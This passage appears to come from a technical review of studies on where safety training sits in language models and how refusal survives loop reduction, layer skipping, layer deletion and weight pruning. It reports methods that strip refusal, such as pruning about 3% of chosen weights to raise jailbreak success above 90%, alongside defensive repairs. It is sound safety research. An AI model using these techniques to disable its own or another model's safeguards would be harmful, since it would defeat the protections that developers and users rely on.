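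*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) did this as part of 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. Nine had at most 350 million parameters, and the other six had 1.3 to 6.9 billion. None of the runs was safety training. The models learned to predict the next word or missing words in Wikipedia sentences, to judge whether one sentence follows another, or to give similar vectors to two versions of the same input (a contrastive objective).

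Billa recorded each model's internal states on 290 fixed inputs, before and after fine-tuning, at seven depths from 10% to 100% of the way through the layers. This gives two matrices at each depth, X and Y, with one row per input. Billa then subtracted the average row from each matrix and compared X with Y using two measures.

Procrustes distance scales both matrices to the same overall size, rotates Y to match X as closely as possible, and measures what difference remains:

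Δ_P = ‖X − YR‖

Here R is the rotation or reflection that best aligns the two matrices, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance ranges from 0, for matrices that differ only by a rotation or reflection, to √2 (about 1.41).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether the inputs that were similar to each other before fine-tuning are still similar afterwards:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

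It equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relationship, so Billa uses 1 − CKA as the amount of change.

Suppose there are three inputs and each state is a single number, with values −1, 0 and 1 before fine-tuning. If the values afterwards are 1, 0 and −1, the Procrustes distance and the CKA change are both 0, because only the signs have flipped. If they are −1, 1 and 0, the Procrustes distance is 1 and the CKA change is 0.75. If they are −1, 2 and −1, both measures reach their maximum. Both measures summarise the whole state, so a change along one direction may barely affect them even if refusal depends on that direction.

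Billa summarised each run by the slope of a straight line fitted to its seven values. A positive slope means that change tends to increase towards the output. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs under ordinary training conditions, which included using the same learning rate in every layer, training only LoRA matrices and freezing the bottom half of the layers. The result also held in two non-transformer models.

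The slope can be positive even when the last layer doesn't change most. After the small model Pythia-160m was trained on a contrastive objective, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 near the input, about 1.17 through the middle and upper layers, and 0.57 at the end, but the slope was still +0.42. How widely the change spread depended more on the model than on the training objective. By the CKA measure, the final layer accounted for 98% of all change in GPT-2 and essentially all of it in OPT-125m, but 47% in Pythia and 41% in BERT-base.

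The training objective mainly affected how steep the slope was. In eight of the nine smaller models, slopes tended to be steeper when the new objective's gradients differed more from pretraining gradients. Supervised training on written refusals uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so by this measure it should produce a fairly gentle slope, although the refusals themselves may still be very different from pretraining text. Billa did not test preference optimization.

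### Holding the size of the updates equal

In the control condition, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every optimizer step so that its size was always one thousandth of the size of that layer's weights:

new W = W + (0.001 × ‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) × ΔW

If a layer's weights have a norm of 50, the rule rescales the update to a norm of 0.05, whether the optimizer's original update had a norm of 0.2 or 0.01. The update's direction stays the same. If larger updates near the output fully explain the slope, this control should remove it.

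The result depended partly on how a layer connects its two parts. In a sequential block the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. In a parallel block both read the same input:

- Sequential: m = h + attention(h), then output = m + MLP(m)
- Parallel: output = h + attention(h) + MLP(h)

The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in most refusal studies use sequential blocks. Among the five small transformers that Billa tested this way, the three with sequential blocks kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 combinations of model and objective. The two with parallel blocks kept it in 2 of 8. (That count leaves out a slope of +0.018, which is positive but only a tenth of its ordinary value.)

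The table shows the slopes for next-word prediction, the objective closest to supervised safety training.

| Model | Block type | Parameters | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Sequential | 125 million | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 | Sequential | 345 million | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia | Parallel | 160 million | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen | Parallel | 350 million | 0.272 | 0.160 |
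| OPT | Sequential | 1.3 billion | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia | Parallel | 1.4 billion | 0.174 | 0.265 |

At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, both block types keep a positive slope. The gap between OPT and Pythia narrows from 0.296 to 0.166 and reverses, so Pythia, the parallel model, now has the steeper slope. Because the order reverses when the models grow tenfold, it is a poor basis for predictions about models with 8 billion parameters or more. Billa makes no causal claim about block type, since the models also differ in training data and tokenizer.

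The control is also hard to interpret. A slope that remains after the control does not necessarily mean that later layers are especially suited to new behaviour, because the residual stream also carries forward the changes from all earlier layers.

A slope that disappears is also ambiguous, because the control altered how much the model changed as well as where. For Pythia-160m on next-word prediction, the average Procrustes distance across the seven depths was about 0.14 under ordinary training and roughly five times as large, 0.71, under equal updates. Contrastive training gave the early layers of the next-word models almost no gradient, and the control enlarged that near-zero signal into full-sized steps that Billa describes as mostly noise. In OPT-125m, the Procrustes distance near the input rose from 0.009 to 1.19, not far from the maximum. Equal updates had scrambled those layers, so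 the result is little evidence of where the model would have learned without the control.

Update size is therefore part of the explanation, but we can't tell from these runs how large a part. They do show that an optimizer setting can flatten the usual depth profile, so the profile is not a fixed property of a model.

### The layers that change most are often not the ones that matter most

Even a reliable depth profile would not identify which changes produce the new behaviour. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…*, trained more than 1,000 models on general, coding, mathematical and language tasks. Weights changed more in layers closer to the output, but the changes that correlated best with improved benchmark scores were about 60% of the way from input to output.

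Zhao, Gong and colleagues tested this more directly by attaching LoRA matrices to only some of the layers. On a benchmark of school mathematics, training only part of the upper middle of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for training every layer. Training only the top fifth of the 1-billion-parameter model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training every layer, even though the top layers changed most when all the layers were trained together.

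Which layers changed most also depends on how change is measured. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions or to reason. Across six pairs, the layers that moved most in the study's map of internal states were not the ones whose weights had changed most.

One study suggests that the layers that matter most in fine-tuning are similar across datasets. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five chat models on five ordinary datasets. They then put groups of original layers back into each fine-tuned model and measured how much its performance on the new task fell. For a given model, the ranking of layers was similar whatever the dataset, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87. They could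 also predict the ranking before fine-tuning, because the layers that mattered most tended to be those where the model's states already differed most from the states in neighbouring layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these shifts came between layers 8 and 14, which overlap with the published safety range of layers 6 to 14.

This looks like evidence that where fine-tuning changes a model depends on the model's earlier training as well as its architecture. The prediction worked for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with correlations of −0.84 to −0.88, but failed for the Llama-2-7B base model, with correlations between −0.31 and +0.15. The two have the same architecture, so earlier training must have created the relationship. The method is therefore more promising for predicting where later fine-tuning will change an aligned model than where safety training will change a base model.

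There is less evidence on preference training. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied internal states from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its base version, one layer at a time, and measured whether this made the base model favour the answers people preferred. The effect was largest in the middle of the 16-layer stack. But the experiment used only one pair of models and 80 pairs of answers, which mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. A regression meant to confirm the result selected layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, meaning that larger differences in that layer's states were associated with smaller gains.

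### Three ways of teaching refusal

In the most relevant comparison, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods of training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second added, before each answer, written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), combines supervised training with a penalty when the preferred answer's odds are not sufficiently higher than the rejected one's.

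Both supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts built around the same safety data. Some of the differences between ORPO and the other two methods could therefore come from the data.

The table shows, in percent, how often models complied with direct and disguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT and how often they refused harmless prompts from XSTest.

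| Training | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal | Gemma: harmful compliance | Gemma: over-refusal | Qwen: harmful compliance | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5 | 6.0 | 72.1 | 0.4 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Supervised | 34.3 | 59.6 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

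To compare the methods' effects inside the models, Nguyen and colleagues extracted a refusal direction at every layer. In all three models, the directions from supervised training and ORPO were more like each other than either was like the direction from training with reasoning. The depth at which harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart, relative to the size of the states, also varied partly with the method. In Llama and Qwen, this separation peaked before the final layer and then fell after supervised training, while after training with reasoning it rose gradually and had no sharp peak.

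Other differences depend on the model. ORPO produced its largest separation in the late layers of Gemma, but in layers 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen. The directions from all three methods became more similar again in Gemma's layers 13 to 21, whereas in Qwen only those from supervised training and ORPO did. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma may differ because it learned partly by imitating a larger model. If so, the cause would be its pretraining rather than its architecture, but three model families are too few to tell which is responsible.

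They also used activation patching, replacing the state at one layer during a harmful prompt with the state from a harmless one. The effect on refusal peaked in the late layers for every method and model. The procedure makes this likely, because a state copied at a late layer already contains what the earlier layers contributed. In a steering test on Gemma trained with reasoning, however, intervening at lower layers worked better. Adding the refusal direction at layers 22 to 26, where the separation was large, cut harmful compliance on another set of disguised requests from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it at the later layers, where patching had the strongest effects, cut compliance only from 38.0% to 32.8%.

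The study also shows that the training method can change whether refusal depends more on attention or on MLPs, at least in some models. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after supervised training was an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under all three methods. But Nguyen and colleagues tested components only in the five layers with the strongest patching effects, so they could not have found an important component near the input.

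### Training only the bottom or the top

Freezing layers shows where training can produce a behaviour, not just where changes occur when every layer is trained. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to Llama-3.1-8B while training only one or three layers at the bottom or top of the model. The first two scores are win rates in percent, the first adjusted for answer length, and the third is out of 10.

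| Layers trained | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 5.67 |
| Top 3 | 4.1 | 10.4 | 6.32 |
| Bottom 1 | 14.9 | 24.8 | 7.37 |
| Bottom 3 | 16.4 | 25.3 | 7.40 |

Before DPO, the model scored 3.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. DPO on all the layers raised these scores to 20.2 and 26.2. Training the bottom layer alone achieved most of the gain on Arena-Hard.

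This is compatible with larger changes in the model's internal states near the output. The top layer can only adjust a state that the layers below have already computed, while a change in the bottom layer alters the input to the 31 layers above it, which can amplify the difference. If each of those layers enlarged it by 10%, it would be about 19 times as large at the top. The internal states would then differ most near the output even though every changed weight was at the bottom.

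The experiment doesn't establish that the bottom is the best place for preference training in general. Zhu and colleagues report only one learning rate for the comparison, and their other experiments show that results can depend heavily on that setting. Training only the top layer left the model with a lower MT-Bench score than it had before DPO, possibly because the learning rate was too high for that layer. In the mathematics experiments of Zhao, Gong and colleagues, training only the bottom fifth did worse than training the middle. The benchmarks in the table measure how much judges like a model's answers, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

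### How much architecture controls

Architecture limits where safety training can change a model. It determines how many layers there are, what information each can access, and how far the effects of a change in an early layer can spread. In models that reuse layers in loops, one set of weights acts at several depths. In Billa's runs, the choice of model also strongly influenced how widely change spread across the layers.

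Within those limits, the developer has a good deal of control over the depth of the change. Developers can freeze layers to restrict which weights change, and Nguyen and colleagues moved the peak of the refusal signal by training the same base model with a different method. The contrast between Llama-2-7B and its chat version shows that earlier training matters too. Knowing that a model has 32 layers and sequential blocks is therefore not enough to predict where its refusal signal will peak.

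None of these studies isolated the effect of architecture on safety training. That would require models that differ only in block type or number of layers, with the same pretraining, refusal data and optimizer. Until someone runs that experiment, it is safer to measure where refusal is located in each aligned model, and again if the training recipe changes.

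## What happens to refusal when layers or weights are removed

Developers remove parts of a language model to make it cheaper to run, and researchers do so to see what depends on those parts. Layer pruning permanently deletes whole layers, while some systems skip layers only for some tokens. A model that reuses one block of layers can run that block fewer times without losing any weights. Weight pruning sets selected weights to zero, but every layer still runs.

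The practical risk of removing layers or weights is that the model stops refusing but can still write a competent answer. Removal can also damage a model so badly that it can't answer anything, which makes it useless but not dangerous. The most informative studies therefore compare how much refusal and how much general ability survive the same removal.

### Running a repeated block fewer times

In a recurrent-depth model, text passes through the same block of layers several times. If h(k) is the model's state after k passes, or loops, and x is the input, then

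h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

where f uses the same weights every time. A final step turns the last state into a prediction of the next token. Whoever runs the model chooses the number of loops, and fewer loops are cheaper and faster.

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) measures how running fewer loops affects refusal in five models. Four are versions of Ouro, which was trained with four loops. Ouro comes in two sizes, each with a standard version and a "Thinking" version that had extra training in reasoning. The fifth, Huginn-0125, repeats only its middle section and was trained with an average of 32 repetitions.

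The researchers gave the models 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and used another model to judge the answers. With fewer loops, a model can produce broken text that the judge misclassifies as harmful help, so the researchers discarded highly repetitive answers before scoring. They measured general ability on 120 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

| Model | Loops | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy | Answers to harmful prompts kept |
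|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.433 | 59% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 2 | 0.565 | 0.236 | 0.700 | 88% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 0.737 | 0.079 | 0.783 | 92% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.308 | 38% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 0.644 | 0.205 | 0.692 | 99% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 0.827 | 0.038 | 0.775 | 100% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.463 | 0.344 | 0.517 | 96% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 0.801 | 0.054 | 0.783 | 100% |
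| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 0.834 | 0.035 | 0.800 | 100% |

Ouro-1.4B-Thinking keeps 89% of its maths accuracy when it runs only two of its four loops, but its harmful compliance rises from 0.038 to 0.205. An operator who checked only the maths score would see a slightly weaker model that needs less compute. The larger model is affected much less at two loops, and its harmful compliance rises sharply only at one loop, where nearly all of its answers are still fluent. A larger judge model rated fewer answers as harmful help, but the pattern was the same.

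The researchers also ran a test without generated text, comparing the probability each model gave to a sentence that begins to comply with the probability it gave to a refusal. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 40.5% of harmful prompts with four loops and on 77.0% with one. On harmless prompts, the figure rose only from 76% to 78%. Ouro-1.4B also shifted towards compliance on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking did not, so the evidence for that model, the largest, comes only from its written answers.

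*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, showed that harmfulness fell as the number of loops rose from one to eight, beyond the four used in training. Azizi and colleagues overlook this report when they describe their newer study as the first to measure safety by number of loops. Their study adds a comparison with general ability and a search for what the missing loops contribute.

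### The model still detects harm after one loop

A probe on the state of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking after one loop separates harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.967, compared with 0.986 after four loops. The other two models in the table show similar results, so the later loops add little information about whether a request is harmful.

Later loops change how the model's state represents harm. Azizi and colleagues extracted a refusal direction after each loop and compared it with the direction at full depth. After one loop, the cosine similarity was 0.412 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.486 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.842 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. They argue that after one loop the model detects harm but does not yet represent it along the direction that produces a refusal.

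Interventions support this account in some of the models. Removing the direction at full depth cut Ouro-1.4B's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 0.950 to 0.130. Most refusals remained after the same edit in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, where the rate fell from 0.980 to 0.750, and in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, where it fell from 0.950 to 0.890. Adding the full-depth direction after one loop raised the refusal gap of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from −0.17 to +0.22, while adding a random direction of the same length raised it only to −0.05. In the other two models, adding the full-depth direction increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts, so the gap barely changed.

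The researchers also suggest that safety survives better at few loops when the refusal direction settles earlier. The largest model fits this pattern, with the highest similarity and the largest share of its refusal gap kept. The two smaller models don't, because Ouro-1.4B-Thinking has a slightly higher similarity than Ouro-1.4B but keeps only 16% of its gap at one loop, compared with 36% for Ouro-1.4B. With only three models and an inconsistent pattern, this is weak evidence that early settling predicts durability.

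### Deleting layers from ordinary models

Reducing computation harms any model, so Azizi and colleagues tested whether ordinary models also lose refusal first. They deleted layers from two ordinary 28-layer models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For every model, they calculated the share of the refusal gap that survived minus the share of maths accuracy that survived. A negative difference means that refusal declined more than maths accuracy.

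| Model and change | Refusal gap kept | Maths accuracy kept | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, one loop | 0.16 | 0.40 | −0.237 | −0.430 to −0.046 |
| Ouro-1.4B, one loop | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.194 | −0.406 to +0.017 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, one loop | 0.56 | 0.65 | −0.090 | −0.250 to +0.072 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, one layer deleted | 0.975 | 0.864 | +0.111 | −0.074 to +0.286 |
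| Qwen3-1.7B, two layers deleted | 0.894 | 0.625 | +0.269 | +0.075 to +0.468 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one layer deleted | 0.81 | 0.51 | +0.297 | +0.062 to +0.568 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, two layers deleted | 0.73 | 0.21 | +0.517 | +0.275 to +0.783 |

The difference is negative in all three looped models and positive in both ordinary models, so the direction of the reversal is consistent. But the evidence for individual models is often weak, since three of the seven intervals include zero: those for Ouro-1.4B, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking and Qwen3-1.7B with one layer deleted.

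The scoring also favours the ordinary models. The researchers discarded broken answers before measuring refusal but not before measuring maths, so broken text lowers the maths score but not the refusal score. Only 35% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to harmful prompts passed the filter with two layers deleted, compared with 98% with one layer deleted. The one-layer comparison is therefore fairer, and it is the one whose interval includes zero. For the Ouro models, the same bias works against the researchers' conclusion. Without the filter, the interval for Ouro-1.4B lies entirely below zero.

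Refusal outlasted maths ability in Qwen3-1.7B, but deleting two layers still lowered the share of harmful prompts the model refused from 80% to 67%. The refusal gap stayed large partly because the model also stopped refusing harmless prompts, which it had done 5% of the time. Among the answers that passed the filter, harmful compliance rose from 8.9% to 14.3%.

Removing more layers breaks the model. With half its layers gone, Qwen3-1.7B solved fewer than 1% of the maths problems, and the judge counted 94% of its answers to harmful prompts and 98% of its answers to harmless ones as refusals. Its low rate of harmful compliance, 6%, is therefore not useful evidence about its safety.

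The most likely reason for the reversal is that deleting layers disrupts the model much more than stopping loops early does. Each layer of an ordinary model learned to work on the states that the layer below it produces, so deleting one gives the next unfamiliar input, and the errors spread through everything the model writes. A refusal is short and formulaic, so it may survive damage that ruins a maths solution of several steps. A looped block learned to take its own output as input, and the output step can read the state after any loop, so a model stopped early still writes fluently. It does lose what the later loops add, including their contribution to refusal, and safety training that scores only the last loop does not reward refusing any earlier.

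If that is right, whether a model loses refusal first depends on whether its general ability survives the removal, so an ordinary model should also lose refusal first if something protects its other abilities.

### Skipping layers for some tokens

Layer-skipping systems provide that case. They train a small component, called a router, to decide which layers each token can skip, with the aim of preserving the model's task performance. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested two such systems on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. FlexiDepth skips whole layers, but only from layer 17 upwards, and DiffSkip skips MLPs. The paper also tested two methods that permanently reduce the model to 24 layers: ShortGPT, which deletes layers, and LaCo, which merges them. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column shows how often the model got stuck repeating itself on WildJailbreak,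 a set of harmful requests.

| Version | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Unsafe answers, HarmBench with jailbreaks | Over-refusal, XSTest | Maths accuracy | Stuck repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 3.8 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 70.4 | 0.0 |
| FlexiDepth | 12.0 | 55.4 | 12.0 | 65.7 | 4.2 |
| DiffSkip | 12.0 | 45.6 | 12.0 | 63.3 | 91.7 |
| ShortGPT | 70.4 | 87.0 | 76.8 | 2.1 | 97.9 |
| LaCo | 20.8 | 62.9 | 46.4 | 2.6 | 88.5 |
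| SafeDepth | 5.7 | 25.3 | 4.0 | 66.6 | 5.2 |

FlexiDepth keeps 93% of the model's maths accuracy, yet its unsafe answers to jailbreaks rise from 9.0% to 55.4%. Refusal again fails before maths ability does, although this model has no loops. The ShortGPT and LaCo results are much harder to interpret, because those models can barely do maths and nearly always get stuck repeating themselves. Li and Harris did not filter out broken text, so many of the "unsafe" answers may contain no usable help. These are among the few direct tests of how layer pruning affects safety. They show that removing a quarter of an aligned model's layers can make it both less safe and more prone to refuse harmless requests, but they do not show that the pruned model can competently help with harmful ones.

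Restoring the skipped layers showed that skipping itself caused FlexiDepth's loss of safety. On WildJailbreak, FlexiDepth gave unsafe answers 41.7% of the time. When Li and Harris ran every layer, the rate fell to 7.6%, close to the original model's 8.3%. Running every layer only while the model read the prompt achieved most of this reduction, lowering the rate to 9.6%. Running every layer only while it wrote the answer lowered the rate to 36.4%. On XSTest, FlexiDepth's over-refusal rate was 12.0% with skipping. It rose to 27.6% when every layer ran only on the prompt, but fell to 7.2% when every layer ran on both the prompt and the answer.

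The published safety layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct are 6 to 12, and FlexiDepth never skips them. A model can therefore keep its supposed safety layers intact and still lose much of its resistance to harmful requests. The upper layers were not all equally important. On one set of WildJailbreak prompts, restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 alone while the model read the prompt cut the rate of unsafe answers from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced the rate only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 did not change it.

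As in the looped models, the model could detect harm. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.946 before any skipping began. Li and Harris then skipped one later layer at a time. In the cases where two judges agreed, this turned six refusals into harmful compliance and left 170 refusals unchanged. The path from detection to refusal seems redundant enough to survive most single-layer skips, but not the loss of many layers at once.

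### Training for the depth at which the model will run

Azizi and colleagues first looked for a way to repair refusal in looped models without retraining. Ouro has a component that stops the loops when it predicts that more will not help. This component might protect refusal by itself if it allowed more loops on harmful prompts. At the setting that stopped earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.44 loops on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones.

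The paper concludes that this early-exit rule does not help, but its results show a benefit in one of the three models, Ouro-1.4B. There, the rule used 46% of the full computation and kept a refusal gap of 0.703, compared with 0.712 at full depth. A fixed number of loops with the same average computation would have given an estimated 0.466. The rule had no such advantage in the other two models. It may have worked in Ouro-1.4B because prompts differ in how many loops they need, whether or not they are harmful. An idealised rule that picked the best number of loops for each prompt would have reached a gap of 0.896 with about 1.5 loops on average. A rule that set the number based only on whether a prompt was harmful did little better than a fixed number.

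The more general repair was to change the safety training. Azizi and colleagues trained LoRA matrices on Ouro-1.4B with 1,200 refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 maths solutions. One version computed the loss after the last loop, as is standard. Another computed it after a loop picked at random for each training example.

| Training | Refusal gap, one loop | Over-refusal, one loop | Harmful compliance, one loop | Refusal gap, four loops | Maths accuracy, four loops |
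|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | +0.264 | 0.400 | 0.270 | +0.737 | 0.783 |
| Last loop | +0.118 | 0.865 | 0.009 | +0.741 | 0.800 |
| Random loop | +0.399 | 0.585 | 0.008 | +0.797 | 0.783 |

Both versions almost eliminated harmful compliance at one loop, but standard training did so by making the model refuse nearly everything. Its refusal gap was smaller than the released model's. Random-depth training gave a gap more than three times as large, though the model still refused 58.5% of harmless prompts, which would make it a poor assistant. At two loops the model was more usable, with a gap of +0.701 and 27.5% of harmless prompts refused.

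The advantage held across three training runs with different random seeds. The one-loop gap ranged from +0.371 to +0.520 with random depths and from +0.024 to +0.118 with the last loop only. Maths accuracy at full depth averaged 0.750 over the three random-depth runs, compared with 0.789 for standard training and 0.783 for the released model. These differences amount to four or five answers out of 120, so the method lowers accuracy little, if at all.

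The results for Huginn-0125 are less favourable than the headline figure suggests. After standard training, the model's harmful compliance was 0.031 at 32 loops and 0.194 at four. Random-depth training kept it at or below 0.040 at every tested setting from 1 to 32 loops. But from four loops upwards, the gap between the model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts was smaller than with standard training (+0.379 compared with +0.453 at four loops). At one loop the gap was +0.003, meaning the model refused both kinds of prompt almost equally often.

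A looped model isn't always safest at its full number of loops, either. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the two standard Ouro models with plain harmful prompts and automated jailbreaks. More loops lowered attack success for the plain prompts but could raise it for the jailbreaks. After supervised safety training or DPO, Ouro-1.4B resisted jailbreaks fairly well at two loops and much less well at three and four, while Ouro-2.6B was most vulnerable at three.

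Wang and colleagues also tried averaging the DPO loss over all four loops, but this did not beat ordinary DPO. Attack success was 21.9% with averaging and 21.1% with ordinary DPO on the smaller model, and 45.2% and 44.9% on the larger. Random-depth training also gives every loop equal weight on average, but its benefit is compatible with this result. It led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts, which attack success does not measure, and did not lower harmful compliance at one loop any further than standard training did.

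Wang and colleagues got much better results with SafeBridge, which gives the later loops small adjustments of their own, lets some of them use the state after the second loop directly, and trains on answers labeled safe or unsafe. It cut overall attack success to 4.6% on the smaller model and 9.9% on the larger, though it over-refused somewhat more than DPO at some loop counts.

For ordinary models, Li and Harris's *SafeDepth* trains the router with feedback on whether complete answers were safe. Compared with FlexiDepth, it more than halved unsafe answers to HarmBench jailbreaks and also reduced over-refusal on XSTest. However, the unsafe rate was still 25.3%, nearly three times that of the full model, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.0% to 58.8%.

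### Removing selected weights

Pruning individual weights can do far more damage to refusal for its size than removing whole layers, because researchers can choose weights that matter for refusal and little else. The best-known early result is in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). In Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13-billion-parameter version, removing about 3% of the weights raised attack success from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed largely the same. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal phrase, so the success rate is a better measure of lost refusal than of how useful the answers would be for causing harm.

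Removing the weights that mattered least for safety instead slightly increased resistance to jailbreaks, so the share of weights removed is a poor predictor of how much refusal will survive. Zhao and colleagues later disabled refusal by targeting an even smaller share of the model, although studies differ on which weights refusal depends on.

Because refusal depends on few weights, researchers have also tried to spread it more widely during training, as in *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026).

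Pruning meant only to save computation can weaken refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio et al., 2025) tested a method that drops different parts of the weight matrices depending on the input, and measured how often the pruned model failed to refuse prompts that the unpruned model refused. At a pruning ratio of 15%, the rate was 29% for Llama-2-7B-Chat but only 6% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

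The alternative method checks whether a prompt produces internal states in the model similar to those produced by known harmful prompts. If so, it keeps the parts of the model that are most active on harmful prompts. At a pruning ratio of 30%, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of the test prompts with this method, 38% with the standard method and 32% with random pruning. The alternative method also led to the most refusals in the other two models tested. The size of the improvement for Llama-2-7B-Chat is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting sets of relative improvements.

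### Pruning that raises refusal

Researchers can also remove the weights that support harmful answers. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed about 3% of the parameters of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a model with weak safeguards. Unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.17%, and the refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. But over-refusal also rose, from 22.7% to 46.0%, and the model's general usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10.

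By these figures, the refusal gap grew from 33 to about 47 percentage points, although the harmful and harmless prompts came from different benchmarks. Refusals therefore rose more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. But the pruned model also refused nearly half of the harmless test prompts, which is a serious drawback. The drawback was smaller in a 23-billion-parameter Mistral model, where unsafe answers fell from 15.8% to 3.8% and over-refusal rose from 16.3% to 24.3%. These results depended on choosing the weights carefully. When Si and colleagues pruned 3% uniformly in a single pass, the smaller model still gave unsafe answers 11.2% of the time, and its usefulness score fell sharply to 2.70.

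Removing far fewer weights can also change how a model responds to harmful requests. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters of three aligned models, which is 40,000 to 80,000 parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. The models gave far fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks and kept most of their general abilities. Removing a similar number of random weights, or the next weights in the ranking, did not have the same effect.

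The pruned models refused more, including some harmless questions about personal finance, and they followed instructions less well. Extra refusal does not fully explain the result, because when the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. Removing the weights that support refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Refusing a harmful request and being able to fulfil it therefore depend on largely separate weights.

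The two abilities also differ in layer depth. Orgad and colleagues traced refusal to a short run of consecutive layers, while the weights behind harmful answers were spread more widely across the model's layers. Deleting a few layers could therefore remove much of a model's refusal and leave most of its capacity for harm, if refusal depended on those layers and the rest of the model still worked without them. The damage to Qwen3-1.7B shows that this last condition is hard to meet when deleting whole layers, whereas pruning individual weights can meet it easily.

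## What quantization does to refusal

Quantization deletes no layers and no weights, but storing each weight with fewer bits limits the values it can take. At 4 bits there are only sixteen, and the model takes up about a quarter of the memory it needed at 16 bits. Someone who runs a chat model on a phone or laptop usually has a 4-bit copy and not the version that the developer tested, as Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

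One proposed explanation for refusals lost to quantization is that safety fine-tuning changes the weights so little that rounding erases the changes and the base model's behaviour returns. This can happen, but the arithmetic of rounding gives no reason to expect it in general.

### Why rounding doesn't simply erase small updates

The simplest quantizer rounds each weight w to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid with step s:

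Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

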